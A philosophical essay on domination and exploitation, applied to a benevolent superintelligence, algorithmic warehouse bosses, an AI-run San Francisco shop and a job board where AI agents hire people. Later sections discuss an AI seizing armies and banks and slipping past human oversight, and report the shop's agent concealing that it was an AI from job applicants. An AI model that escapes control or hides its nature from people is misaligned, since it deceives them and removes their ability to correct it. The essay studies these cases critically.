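Gädeke's view would also be a problem for Vrousalis's theory that exploitation is domination for self-enrichment. In Vrousalis's example, a passer-by will pull a woman out of a pit in the desert only if she agrees to work for him for life. He has power over her because he happened to come along. On Gädeke's account, this power is an opportunistic capacity, so he doesn't dominate the woman when he makes the offer. Vrousalis could not accept this and still call the offer itself exploitative.

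### The slave nobody owns

Hasan's point about people whom anyone might enslave is easiest to test on a slave without an owner. Suppose a citizen can become the owner of an unclaimed slave by taking him to a magistrate. Davus is a slave whose owner died without heirs, and nobody has claimed him yet. He weaves baskets and keeps what he earns. No one gives him orders or profits from his work, so on most accounts no one exploits him.

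Davus is in a worse position than Nell was between jobs. None of the thirty mill owners could make her work for him unless she agreed, but any citizen can take Davus by the arm and lead him away. Since each citizen can do this alone, Davus might complain of domination even if they never act together. Their potential rivalry doesn't help him either, because the first to reach him will own him.

Pettit distinguishes between an agent who can already interfere with someone and the possibility that such an agent will come along. An agent who already has this power dominates, however unlikely he is to use it. The possibility that one will come along is only a risk of domination, which matters to the extent that it is probable. On this view, any citizen who knows about Davus and could easily walk over to his hut dominates him now, even if she is too kind ever to do it, so Davus may have hundreds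 of dominators although he has no legal owner.

But suppose Davus moves to a remote valley where nobody knows he exists. A hunter might find him, but until then nobody knows of any power to seize him. Pettit would therefore have to say that Davus is at risk of domination but not dominated. Davus might find this odd, because the law he is hiding from has not changed.

Gädeke calls what remains systemic domination. Her example is a woman in the sexist society who works at a helpdesk for women, lives in a women's community and has no man in her life with a ready capacity to interfere with her. She is still subject to norms she had no part in shaping, which prescribe how other people should treat her. The same is true of Davus in the valley. Gädeke does not think the system has power apart from the people in it. Many people keep slavery going through their everyday behaviour, but they do not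 each dominate Davus.

On Hasan's view in *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, the institution of slavery dominates Davus in the valley just as it does in the town. According to the encyclopedia, Hasan thinks individuals as such never dominate, so even a citizen who seized Davus would not, as an individual, be dominating him. That is hard to accept, because from then on Davus would have to worry about what this particular man wanted.

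These answers differ on what would count as a remedy. A better hiding place would reduce the risk that someone will capture Davus, but it would not change his standing, because anyone would still be allowed to own him. On Pettit's view, a man who hides well enough has already escaped domination, though Pettit still has good reason to support abolition, since it would remove the risk for everyone in Davus's position.

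### Choices or equal status

An ordinary slave loses both control over his choices and his standing as an equal. The mugger's victim loses only control over his choices, and Davus in his valley has lost mainly his standing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about which loss is fundamental. On a choice account, domination is primarily a threat to what people can choose, and low status matters because it exposes their choices to other people's power. On a status account, domination is primarily a denial of equality, and interference matters because it reflects that denial.

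Pettit defines domination by the power to interfere with choices, but he has also written that it deprives people of "the ability to command attention and respect". Gädeke thinks the second idea is better, and that counting muggers as dominators obscures it. She uses it to answer Christian List and Laura Valentini, who object that on Pettit's theory a justly imprisoned criminal might count as free. Gädeke replies that such a prisoner has lost many free choices but may still be a free person. The same is true of a mugger's victim, whose equal standing the courts confirm when they punish the mugger.

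Others also emphasise status. In *What Is the Point of Nondomination?*, Devon Cass argues that the aim of protecting people from domination is better understood as giving them a civic status as equals than as making them free. The encyclopedia reports that Melvin Rogers finds a related concern in nineteenth-century black American writers such as David Walker and Maria Stewart. Rogers argues that laws restraining white Americans were necessary but not enough, because white Americans also had to stop regarding black people as worth less.

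We can test the two accounts by imagining people who have a great deal of power over one another but no difference in status. Andreas Schmidt's 2018 paper *Domination without Inequality?* describes a Wild West where everyone is an extremely good shot. Whoever shoots first will almost certainly kill the other person, nobody takes revenge, and no law punishes the killer. Schmidt thinks the gunslingers dominate one another. Each has unchecked power over everyone else's life, and none has more of it than the rest.

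Pettit's definition of a dominated choice seems to support Schmidt, because it requires another agent who can interfere more or less at will, but doesn't require that agent to be the stronger of the two. Equal power doesn't seem to provide a check, because a gunslinger who threatens to retaliate can't do so once he is dead, and nobody in this town will do it for him.

Callum Zavos MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, denies that this is domination. He thinks Schmidt's view is coherent but would force most philosophers to give up other beliefs about domination. They could no longer say that it always involves mastery, servitude or the denial of equal status, since nobody in the town is anybody's master. The concept would also be less useful for explaining what a kindly slaveholder and a decent husband in a patriarchal society have in common, because the similarity seems to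 have a lot to do with inferiority. And it would be harder to maintain that domination is always objectionable in some way.

MacRae's last point is easier to see in a friendlier setting. Two climbers roped together on a cliff have equal and unchecked power over each other's lives, since either could cut the rope and call it an accident, but neither would normally have a complaint. Schmidt could answer that the climbers chose to depend on each other, whereas the people in his town may have been born there.

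MacRae is less convincing when he says that equals can still look one another in the eye. The gunslingers have no reason to defer to one another as superiors, but they have good reason to be afraid. People pass Pettit's test only if they have no reason for either deference or fear, so by that test the gunslingers probably do dominate one another.

Gädeke agrees with Schmidt that giving everyone a gun may not end domination, but she does not agree that the result is mutual domination. In the sexist society, people may still rob a woman with impunity when she has a gun, but they may not do this to a man. Schmidt's town has no such division, so on Gädeke's account it seems to have no domination. That would change if a newcomer arrived who was slow on the draw. Gädeke thinks domination is widespread in a state of nature because the lack of institutions systematically favours the forceful. Everyone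 in town would therefore dominate the newcomer, although no norm permits them to shoot her.

### Domination and inferiority

Niko Kolodny's 2023 book *The Pecking Order* proposes that we should worry mainly about inferiority. He thinks people have a claim against others not to be set beneath them in a social hierarchy, and he calls the complaint of those who are set beneath others one of subordination. A hierarchy can be less objectionable if, for example, it lasts only briefly or is easy to leave. A mugging is brief, so Kolodny has less reason than Pettit to treat it as a serious case.

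Pettit compares the two complaints in his 2026 paper. He accepts that they draw on the same examples, since slavery is wrong for many reasons, but he thinks that they differ in several ways:

- **Who can be responsible.** A state or a company can dominate a person. Kolodny thinks that only one human being can be another's superior, and that ranking a person below a collective body would be a kind of category mistake.
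- **What people have to be aware of.** Someone may learn years later that an official could have had him arrested at any time. Pettit says that he was dominated all along. Subordination has to show up in how the parties think or behave.
- **What would end it.** On Pettit's reading, a powerful person can stop subordinating someone by refusing to use or endorse his power, but he can't stop dominating her in this way.

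Pettit illustrates the last difference with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which the law and customs of the time give Torvald power over his wife Nora. Pettit says that if Nora's problem were subordination, Torvald's complete good will towards her would solve it. This doesn't seem to follow, because on Pettit's own summary of Kolodny, the weaker party's submission can be enough for subordination. If Nora is still anxious about what Torvald could do, or grateful that he doesn't do it, his good will has not solved her problem. But Pettit is right that changes of attitude alone could end subordination as he describes it, whereas only a change in Torvald's power could end the domination.

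Kolodny's objections to republicans amount to a version of the coalition problem. If a person or group can dominate others merely by being able to interfere with them, nobody could ever escape domination. Pettit again replies that a power someone might acquire is not yet domination. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, replies instead that Kolodny's objections are much weaker against Gädeke's account, on which a mere ability to interfere is domination only if it rests on a structural inequality of power.

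Icardi also thinks Gädeke can explain a case that Kolodny has trouble with. An unemployed person may be low in a social hierarchy without yet being under any particular employer, as Nell was over the weekend. Kolodny writes that one person cannot have greater power over another if they don't interact, so it isn't obvious whom the unemployed person ranks below. Gädeke's idea of systemic domination covers this case without requiring us to identify a superior.

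In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) replies that if Gädeke escapes his objections, it is because her theory is really about inferiority. He adds that his own view already covers people with no particular superior, since it considers having more power than someone as well as having power over them. He imagines a society where many drivers give lifts to white hitchhikers and none give lifts to black ones. A driver who passes a black hitchhiker doesn't seem to interfere with his choices, but white people are still better placed to get what they want from others.

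Kolodny contrasts bondage, in which a person has one master, with caste, in which every member of a higher group counts as her superior. Davus's situation is closer to caste. This explains his complaint in the valley even if no one there dominates him. Kolodny finds it strained to speak of domination when no person, group or thing dominates. Gädeke says that the people who keep the norms going do not dominate, and the people whom the norms favour may have no power to affect the victim. Kolodny suggests that we could call the favoured people a dominant group, but not a dominating one.

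His reply clarifies the disagreement about the mugger. Pettit is mostly concerned with people's exposure to someone else's power, and Gädeke with their social rank. The woman in the park is exposed to another person's power, Davus in the valley suffers from his low rank, and an ordinary slave suffers from both. Described this way, the cases depend less on which complaint we call "domination". But philosophers who use the word still need to say which they mean, because the two accounts differ about anyone who has power but no recognised authority.

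### Power without recognised authority

Suppose a retired engineer discovers that she can open the floodgates above a town from her kitchen. Nobody gave her the right to do this, and the council would have her arrested if it found out.

On Pettit's account, she dominates the townspeople if she knows what she can do, could readily do it, and faces no effective outside check. It doesn't matter that she is fond of the town, or that nobody there has heard of her. On Gädeke's account, norms or institutions must also enable her power and leave the townspeople in a lower position. No norms or institutions do this here, so she is a danger to the town but does not dominate it. That might change if a court ruled that the controls were her private property, or if the townspeople habitually did whatever she asked.

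Norms can support power without anyone openly approving of it. Gädeke says a mugger who avoids capture only because he is clever does not dominate his victims. But she thinks endemic crime may be part of a pattern of domination when it occurs in a poor, racialised neighbourhood with no police presence, in a state that otherwise works well. The muggers go unpunished in both cases, so we have to ask why nobody stops them.

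She doubts that any human could gain robust power over others unless people at least tacitly allowed it, except perhaps on an island with two inhabitants. She doesn't consider a deity or an alien powerful enough to need no one's support and escape human control, because she thinks of status and domination as social practices between humans.

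## A benevolent superintelligence: can a machine dominate?

Gädeke leaves out beings that could control people without anyone's support, but some eminent computer scientists think humans may build such a being. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, said of future computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people who worry about this have tried to make it more likely that any superintelligence, a system far better than humans at almost every intellectual task, will care about human welfare. They call this the Friendly AI problem.

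Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that solving this problem would still leave people unfree. Suppose a friendly superintelligence runs the world's hospitals, banks and power stations. It cures diseases, prevents wars and hardly ever overrules anyone. On Sparrow's argument, people would live very well under it but, like the pets of kind owners, would not be free.

### Why kindness is not enough

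Sparrow starts from Pettit's definition of domination. His argument has roughly six steps:

1. One agent dominates another if it has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in certain of the other's choices, whether or not it wants to.
2. Interference is arbitrary unless the people it affects can contest it and, if they remain unconvinced, stop it.
3. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices, and they could not stop it.
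4. Making the machine friendly would change what it wants to do, but not what it can do.
5. A friendly superintelligence would therefore dominate people.
6. Domination makes people unfree, so they have a strong reason not to create such a machine.

The third step, that the machine could defeat human attempts to limit its power, is an assumption. Sparrow calls it "an article of faith" among writers on superintelligence, and he takes no view on whether anyone will build such a machine.

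Sparrow considers several ways a friendly machine might avoid dominating people. It might interfere only when this was good for them, but a benevolent dictator does the same. It might ask people what they wanted and carry out their decisions. Governments can do this too, but citizens can overthrow a government that stops listening. Or its makers might ensure that it never wanted to harm anyone. Sparrow replies that it could still harm people if it did want to. They would be free only if it could not act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could limit a superintelligence in this way, and he is unsure whether a machine so limited would be an agent at all.

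None of the six steps is about what the machine gains. The comparison with dog owners would work equally well for someone who takes in a bad-tempered old dog out of duty. Suppose the machine would rather spend its time proving theorems, but gives up half its computers to run the hospitals. It then makes a sacrifice to look after people, like the loving parents in Pettit's state of nature. The patients' treatment still depends on the machine choosing to continue it. On Vrousalis's theory, this machine dominates people but does not exploit them, because it does not enrich itself.

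### The comparison with God

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) objects that the same argument would condemn a benevolent God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's idea of a God who is all-powerful, knows everything and always does what is best, and leaves aside the God who played a part in the deaths of Job's children. Swinburne's God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overrule him. If this is reason enough not to want a friendly superintelligence, it seems to be reason enough to hope that God does not exist. Luck thinks this conclusion may surprise people who share Pettit's idea of freedom.

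Luck then looks for a difference between the two cases. God's goodness doesn't provide one, because Sparrow has already said that a dictator's good intentions are not enough. God might consult people before acting, but they couldn't look him in the eye as equals or remove him if he stopped consulting them.

The remaining possibility is that God cannot want to do wrong. Luck points out that people don't usually conclude from this that God is not an agent. Most humans cannot want to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. He concludes that a machine might also be an agent even if it cannot want to act in an unfriendly way.

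Luck may overlook a difference between God and a benevolent machine. Sparrow says people would be free under a machine that could not act against their interests. A God who is good by nature comes closer to meeting this condition than a machine whose goodness depends on its engineers. But he doesn't quite meet it, because doing what is best might sometimes mean acting against human interests for the sake of others.

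Luck uses a case of this kind to argue that people should not want complete freedom. He imagines that humans, corrupted by luxury, decide to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. In one future, their superintelligence cannot act against human interests, and the humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In another, it stops them. The second future is better, although the humans in it are less free. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while still allowing something to dominate them for the right reasons. He compares this with child-rearing. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents cannot give children adequate care and intimacy without some power they could misuse with impunity.

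This reply accepts that the machine dominates people and disputes only whether that must be bad. Republicans could agree with Luck about the aliens, because humans dominate other civilisations if they can wipe them out at will. The machine may therefore prevent more domination than it causes. Sparrow also allows that people might, in some circumstances, be wise to become a machine's pets.

The comparison helps less in deciding whether to build the machine. Swinburne's God is good by definition, whereas the machine would be good only if its makers succeeded, and people would have no way to correct it if they failed. Someone could hope that a good God exists and still think it reckless to try to make one. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator.

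### Is the machine an agent?

Sparrow and Luck mostly treat a superintelligence as an agent. Republicans who follow Pettit, such as Lovett, think only agents can dominate, and much of the software already in use probably has no beliefs or desires to act on.

Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms have no will and so cannot dominate anyone. They think government by algorithm could even reduce domination, because less would depend on an official's discretion or mood. But they add that a bank's customers must be able to challenge the decisions of its lending software. Otherwise the software might "simply transmit the will of its creators". Hamilton thinks people need ways to hold both algorithms and their developers to account.

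Maas (2025) also uses lending software as an example in *Freedom in the Digital Age*. A bank trains a program on old loan applications, and the program learns to reject people from a certain postcode. An applicant needs the bank's approval but may be unable to find out why the program turned her down. Maas argues that the developers and the bank therefore have power over her through the program.

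Elsewhere she seems to blame the program itself. The abstract of Maas (2025), a short paper in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, describes a relation of domination "between the AI and the person subjected to the AI". In a footnote in the longer work, she says we can think of an algorithmic system as an agent because, unlike a tree, it changes state depending on whom it is dealing with. This is a very weak test of agency, since an automatic door also passes it.

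However, Maas says in the same chapter that she speaks of technology dominating people only as "a short-hand". People develop these systems, use them and interpret the results. When she asks who dominates the citizens of digital societies, she names innovators, and AI labs in particular. So her considered view is that the people behind the system dominate. This is more plausible for lending software than for a superintelligence, because Pettit requires a dominator to know that it has power over someone, and lending software doesn't know this.

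She may count too many cases as domination, though. She says that everyone in a modern digital society is dominated by "potential successful innovators", because companies can release new products before lawmakers have written any rules for them. On Pettit's view, a company that might one day acquire power over someone poses only a risk of domination.

A superintelligence would be a much more plausible dominator than lending software. It could choose among plans, predict how people would react to them, and know what it could do to everyone. It might have no feelings, but a company has none apart from those of its members, and Pettit and List still count well-organised companies as agents.

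A stricter view, based on the work of John Haugeland, is that a machine can have goals only if it "gives a damn", which would require a body and a place in the social world. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, replies that future systems might give a damn, and that even if they didn't, they might pursue goals in a way that threatens people. Someone who still denies that machines have real desires could object to living under one, but their objection would be closer to the one against Blunt's automated apartheid, where people are subject to a system rather than to anybody's will.

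### Power to and power over

Even if the machine is an agent, it can become powerful without people losing power. Bales distinguishes power to do things from power over others. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer and becomes rich has more power to do what she wants, and so do the patients she cures. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't. It can be legitimate, as when a good basketball coach decides how the team trains, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Bales calls it domination only when it is illegitimate.

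A common argument in AI safety is that capable systems will seek power because money, computers and technology help with almost any goal. Bales points out that this argument is about power to do things. To show that people would lose out, we would also have to show that the systems would take resources people need, or use their new abilities to control them.

He distinguishes domination from incapacitation, in which people lose the means to build a good life for themselves, and from disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops. Sparrow's friendly machine dominates everyone but need not incapacitate anyone.

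Disenfranchisement can also happen without much domination. Bales imagines AI systems settling most of the galaxy while humans keep the Earth, perhaps because human weapons would survive a first attack. Humans would have almost no say in the future of civilisation as a whole, but they could retaliate against the machines, a check that Schmidt's gunslingers lacked.

Bales thinks it is fairly clear that people would be at the mercy of AI systems that had gained control of armies and economies. He is less sure that the systems would actively control people. One reason to do so would be to use human labour, but this applies only in what he calls the Goldilocks zone, where a system is strong enough to control people but not capable enough to do all their work better itself. Even there, trade might require fewer resources and carry less risk than force.

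As machines become more capable, they may have less reason to exploit people but be more able to dominate them. A machine past the Goldilocks zone has little to gain from anyone's work, yet it can interfere with people more easily than ever.

### A very large mugger

Suppose that one night the friendly machine took control of the world's armies, banks and power stations without permission. Every government condemned it and every court declared its orders void, but nobody could remove it. It has treated people kindly ever since.

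On Pettit's view, a benevolent superintelligence dominates the people under its power. On Gädeke's, it seems not to, because no norm or institution supports its power, just as none supports a mugger's. Power in human societies usually needs such support to last. The machine's power would last without it, so we have to decide whether durability or social support matters more for domination.

If domination depends on support, the machine could rule for a thousand years without dominating anyone, provided people never accepted its rule. This is hard to believe. The case is like that of the man in the cellar, except that there are no police outside who might find him. Gädeke could reply that people would keep their equal standing with one another, much as prisoners of war keep their ranks in the camp. That is worth something, but people would still be at the machine's mercy, as the prisoners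 are at the mercy of their guards.

People might also come to accept a machine's authority gradually. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes how this could happen with a superintelligence that begins with a limited legal role. Legislatures see that it does its job better than officials did, and vote to give it more work. In a pandemic or a financial crash it exceeds its authority, and they approve this afterwards because it succeeded. The limits of its role are also hard to define, since a machine in charge of energy has good reasons to take an interest in transport.

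After fifty years, courts might refuse to hear complaints against the machine. A doctor who contradicted it might lose her licence, and people might think her a fool for trying. Gädeke's account would now count this as domination, with the judges, the licensing board and the neighbours as peripheral agents. For Pettit, the machine dominated people before anyone deferred to it, but their deference makes the situation worse by making it harder to object. (If Pettit is right that Kolodny thinks only a human being can be another's superior, the machine would not subordinate anyone in Kolodny's sense, however low they bowed.)

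Deference also affects what people can do about the machine. They could repeal the laws that favour it and stop treating its decisions as final. This would restore their standing, but the machine could still switch off the electricity. Lending software, by contrast, gets most of its power from people's willingness to act on its scores. If every bank used the same program and the courts would not question it, a change in the law might be enough to free the applicants.

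### When the overseers cannot keep up

The usual republican answer to uncontrolled power is an institution that checks it. Rost argues that this works only if the checkers are roughly comparable in ability to those they check. He uses central banks as an example. Central bankers know more about money than most legislators do, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers about their decisions, and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work, so legislators can still replace the governor of a bank that explains itself badly.

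Rost then considers a superintelligence with a limited legal mandate, which humans must renew periodically and can override. This institution is well designed on paper, but people might be unable to understand the machine's explanations, judge its answers to their questions, or enforce any penalty against it. The checks would fail together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to assess the machine for themselves.

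Republicans would normally respond to domination by reforming the institution or replacing the officials. Rost says that when the gap in ability is itself the source of domination, "this prescription loses its target". A new mandate would not make people any more able to enforce it. He thinks better institutional design cannot solve this problem and that we need a new theory of what it means to control someone more capable than oneself.

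This conclusion may seem to follow from the definitions, since Rost describes a machine that people cannot understand and then applies standards that require them to understand it. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, as central banks largely pass the accountability test and sentencing software partly fails the legitimacy test. This shows that the standards can be met, but not that the machine he describes could have met them.

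Greater ability also doesn't by itself give a machine power over anyone. A chess program can beat every human, but it dominates nobody, because all it can do is choose moves. To dominate anyone, a superintelligence would need access to computer networks or factories, or people willing to act on its behalf. Republicans can therefore still target, at least at first, what people allow the machine to control. If it could trick or persuade its way past any such limit, as many writers on the subject believe, republicans could target only the decision to build it, which is where Sparrow thinks people should act.

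Rost suggests that several superintelligent systems with different aims might check one another, and Bales notes that systems that cared about people might build institutions to restrain those that did not. This could make people safer, but it may not be enough for republicans. Maas explains that the people subject to a power must have some control over it themselves, so control by a third party is not enough. If people controlled none of the systems, they would be like Simpson's slave with three masters, who is safe only until two of them agree. People would hold a check themselves if they had weapons that could survive a first attack, but they would have to keep those weapons out of reach of machines much cleverer than they are.

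Rost also mentions a constraint strong enough to prevent arbitrary interference however capable the machine becomes. Its makers might, for example, find a way to make it unable to want to act against people. They would first have to decide what acting against people means, and Sparrow warns that a machine with a fixed idea of human interests might end up at odds with what people want. As long as the makers could change the design and nobody could check them, they would be the dominators. If they made it unalterable and then died, people would be living under the rules of a dead lawgiver, as in Blunt's example, though the rules might be very good.

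## A shop and a job board where AI agents hire people

The software that manages workers today is far less capable than a superintelligence, and the companies that use it can switch it off. But a worker can already be taking instructions from a program while people she never meets profit from her work.

### A warehouse run by software

The economist Yanis Varoufakis writes about warehouse and delivery workers whose managers are "algo-bosses". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these algorithms can fire workers and cut their hours, and they set the efficiency standards workers must meet. The encyclopedia gives this as a modern example of something close to having a master, except that no agent fills the master's role.

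Suppose a warehouse has a hundred packers, and its software sets each week's target at the average number of parcels they packed per hour the week before. Anyone who falls short loses a shift. The first target is 60 parcels an hour. The packers hurry to stay above it, so the next target is 63, then 66. Nobody at the company chose 66, and the managers may not know the figure.

The packers are in a race like the one between the fishing crews who set out before dawn. The village still landed the same number of fish, but the warehouse now sends out 10 per cent more parcels for the same hourly wage, and the company keeps the difference. The company also bought the software and can change its formula or turn it off. Republicans usually say that in such cases people dominate others through a system, and that seems right here. The managers know they can take away anyone's shifts, though they may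 not know this week's target.

A packer who loses a shift will have more trouble finding someone to complain to. Her supervisor may only be able to read out what is on the screen, with no more discretion than Blunt's admissions officer. She could go to a union or a court, or ask to see whoever chose the formula. The software makes that person hard to find, but it doesn't hide the company's profit.

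In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Claire Benn and Seth Lazar (2022) discuss the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data in order to steer what they do. One objection is that this exploits people. Benn and Lazar distinguish an interactional form of the objection, about what one party does to another, from a structural form, about the social arrangement that many such dealings add up to. They argue that the structural form is stronger for objections based on exploitation, privacy and manipulation alike.

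The warehouse helps show why they might be right. Suppose one packer complains that the company used the record of her movements to speed up everyone else. Her record is one of a hundred, and the target would hardly change without it, so a fair price for it might be a few cents. But together the records get the company a tenth more work from everybody, and the packers cannot refuse to supply them or vote on the formula. Her complaint is much stronger when it is about this arrangement rather than her own record. She may also have an ordinary interactional complaint if her wage is too low for packing 66 parcels an hour.

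### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests how well AI agents run real businesses, opened a small shop called Andon Market in April 2026. The founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and put $100,000 in a bank account, according to *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. They gave an AI agent called Luna a debit card and told it to turn a profit. Luna runs on Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic.

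The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Luna can watch the shop through security cameras, but it needs people to unlock the door and fill the shelves. Fortune (2026) reports two full-time employees, while The Star reports three. Luna paid one of them, Felix Johnson, $24 an hour and the other two, both women, $22. When asked about the difference, Luna said Johnson had more experience. It did not explain why the job came with no health benefits.

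Luna interviewed applicants by video call with its camera off and offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. Accounts differ on what Luna told applicants about being an AI. The Next Web says that Luna did not always disclose this unless someone asked directly, while RetailWire says that Luna refused to tell applicants unless they asked. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) quotes a call in which an applicant remarked that the camera was off and Luna replied, "I'm an AI. I have no face!" All three accounts could be true if Luna told only the applicants who asked or came close to asking.

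Luna left this out of the job advert on the grounds that it would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". That suggests the applicants would have wanted to know. By Wertheimer's test their ignorance matters, because someone who knew the boss was a program might have asked for more money or applied elsewhere. The unfairness was probably small, since anyone who took the job would soon have found out and could have left.

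By September the shop was still losing money. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months the shop had brought in about $20,000 and a little over $60,000 of the budget remained. Andon Labs also had to pay Anthropic about $20,000 for running Luna. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. The same month, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local reporter's account of a visit, under a headline that included the words "No Customers, Nothing Useful".

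#### Who gains from the shop

A shop that loses money can still benefit its founders. SFist (2026) reports that the founders did not expect it to be lucrative. They told the Observer that they were using it to find out what Luna can and cannot handle, and that they would use the results to improve the tests people use to measure AI systems. But Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for the startup.

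The staff help to produce research and publicity, which both benefit Andon Labs. They sell candles, which earns very little, and they also let a program manage them while Andon Labs watches. Even bad work has some value as research and publicity. When one employee kept arriving late, Andon Labs published an account of how Luna handled it and replayed the case with seven AI models. The garment factory owner whose shirts gave people a rash got nothing he wanted from the women's work, but Andon Labs is getting much of what it wanted from the shop, even though hardly anyone visits it.

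Anthropic gains too, because it is owed about as much for running Luna as customers have spent on candles and books. The landlord receives $7,500 a month in rent. Neither necessarily gains from the staff, though, since the rent would be the same if the shop had no staff.

It doesn't follow that Andon Labs exploits its employees. The wages are above the city's legal minimum, and there is no evidence that similar shops pay more. Someone could argue that employees who are also experimental subjects should earn more than ordinary shop assistants. That would be a complaint about how to divide the gains, and Andon Labs, as the employer, is the obvious party to answer it.

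#### Who holds the power

Andon Market's website calls the shop "AI-owned" and carries a message from Luna signed "Owner". *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name, says that if the shop fails, "it's my failure, not a team of engineers pulling levers behind a curtain".

Legally, Andon Labs owns the business through a subsidiary and formally employs everyone who works there, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. The company said in its launch announcement that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone, but added, "For now." According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, people at the lab settle personnel matters and arrange the pay when Luna cancels a shift. Calling Luna the owner therefore hides the company that would receive any profit and have to answer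 a lawsuit.

The shop's first dismissal, which Andon Labs made public in August 2026, shows how the power works in practice. An employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy in the spring but lost track of it, so the lateness continued for months. Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended "parting ways". People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee themselves, because Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation. Andon Labs acknowledged that Luna "needed a nudge from us" (Pirate Wires, 2026). Barmann suspects that the nudge largely decided the outcome.

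Andon Labs could have prevented the dismissal by rejecting Luna's recommendation or by doing nothing. But Petersson said the lab would have overruled Luna only if the decision had been illegal or unethical, which leaves Luna some discretion. If Luna had recommended one more warning, the lab might well have accepted that too. Luna also seems to have decided on its own that Johnson should earn $2 an hour more than his colleagues. So Luna is less like Blunt's admissions officer than like a supervisor whose advice the owner normally takes.

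It is doubtful that Luna could be a dominator on Pettit's view, because a dominator has to know about its power. The post in Luna's name says that it can "technically" fire people, but a language model can produce that sentence without knowing anything, and Luna had forgotten its own attendance rules. This makes little practical difference here, since the people at Andon Labs certainly know what they can do. Californian law normally lets an employer dismiss someone without giving a reason, unless a contract says otherwise.

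The staff don't seem to be afraid of Luna. One told Pirate Wires that this was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called his manager "a damn near non-entity". The employee who later lost the job once asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then reversed the decision, but the employee bought them anyway. People who behave like this presumably don't feel they have to defer to their boss.

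Still, a republican would ask what Luna's mildness depends on. Luna let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning, according to etailment, and was generous about days off. (The Next Web, by contrast, says Luna did warn the employee it later recommended dismissing.) But Petersson mentioned tests in which more ruthless models made more money. In KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, he said the founders would replace the shop's model whenever a better one came out. An employee who enjoys working for Luna therefore depends on which model they install next. Her position is like that of the staff whose manager can dismiss anyone at will but never has, except that the founders can also change Luna's character by replacing the model.

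Andon Labs has some protections against this, and Petersson worries about a future in which ruthless models are free to fire people. A second program checks Luna's actions against its instructions and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule, and people can step in. But the lab, not the staff, controls these protections. etailment reports that Andon Labs has had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law unless the employees monitored compliance themselves.

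The staff also have little authority. When two doctors visited the shop in June and tried to buy something, Luna was offline, and the employee on duty could not take their money because nobody had authorised it. Young would probably count this as a small case of powerlessness. It benefited no one, since the doctors then spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email, and the mugs they ordered arrived broken.

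An employee with a complaint can at least identify the people responsible. She can write to Petersson, ask for the lab employee who acts as Luna's human contact, or sue the company whose name is on her payslip. Finding them would be much harder at a large firm that used the same software and had no interest in publishing its mistakes.

### A job board for AI agents

RentAHuman is a website that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people for tasks in the physical world. Anyone can post a listing through a web browser, but a program can also post one without a person filling in a form. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings visible on 20 February. The median price was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings paid less than $10.

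Of the 303 listings, 99 came through the channels intended for programs. The channel doesn't show whether an AI agent decided to post a listing. A person could have posted any of the 99 with a short script, and software could have posted any of the other 204 through a browser. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, so a program was probably doing the posting, but the timing doesn't show whether anybody had asked for the work.

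Workers couldn't tell from the site's label whether a poster was human, either. The site labeled 300 of the 303 posters "human", including all 99 that came through the channels for programs. Many of these labels may have been correct, since most of the listings came from browsers, but a worker had no way to know which. Account names were no more reliable, because posters could change them. One account had used the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor".

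The uncertainty matters more because some listings asked for help with fraud and other abuses. A worker sees only her small task, so she could take part in a fraud without knowing it. If she found out, she would not know whether she had been working for a criminal, a company or an agent that had misunderstood its instructions.

One of the researchers tried the site as a worker. He applied for a task to follow a public Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof. Nobody accepted his application or paid him, but the page had gained a follower. Mehta and Deshkumar think many requesters get free work this way. They point out that 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" showed no filled places. This is suggestive, but a requester might also close a listing because she changed her mind.

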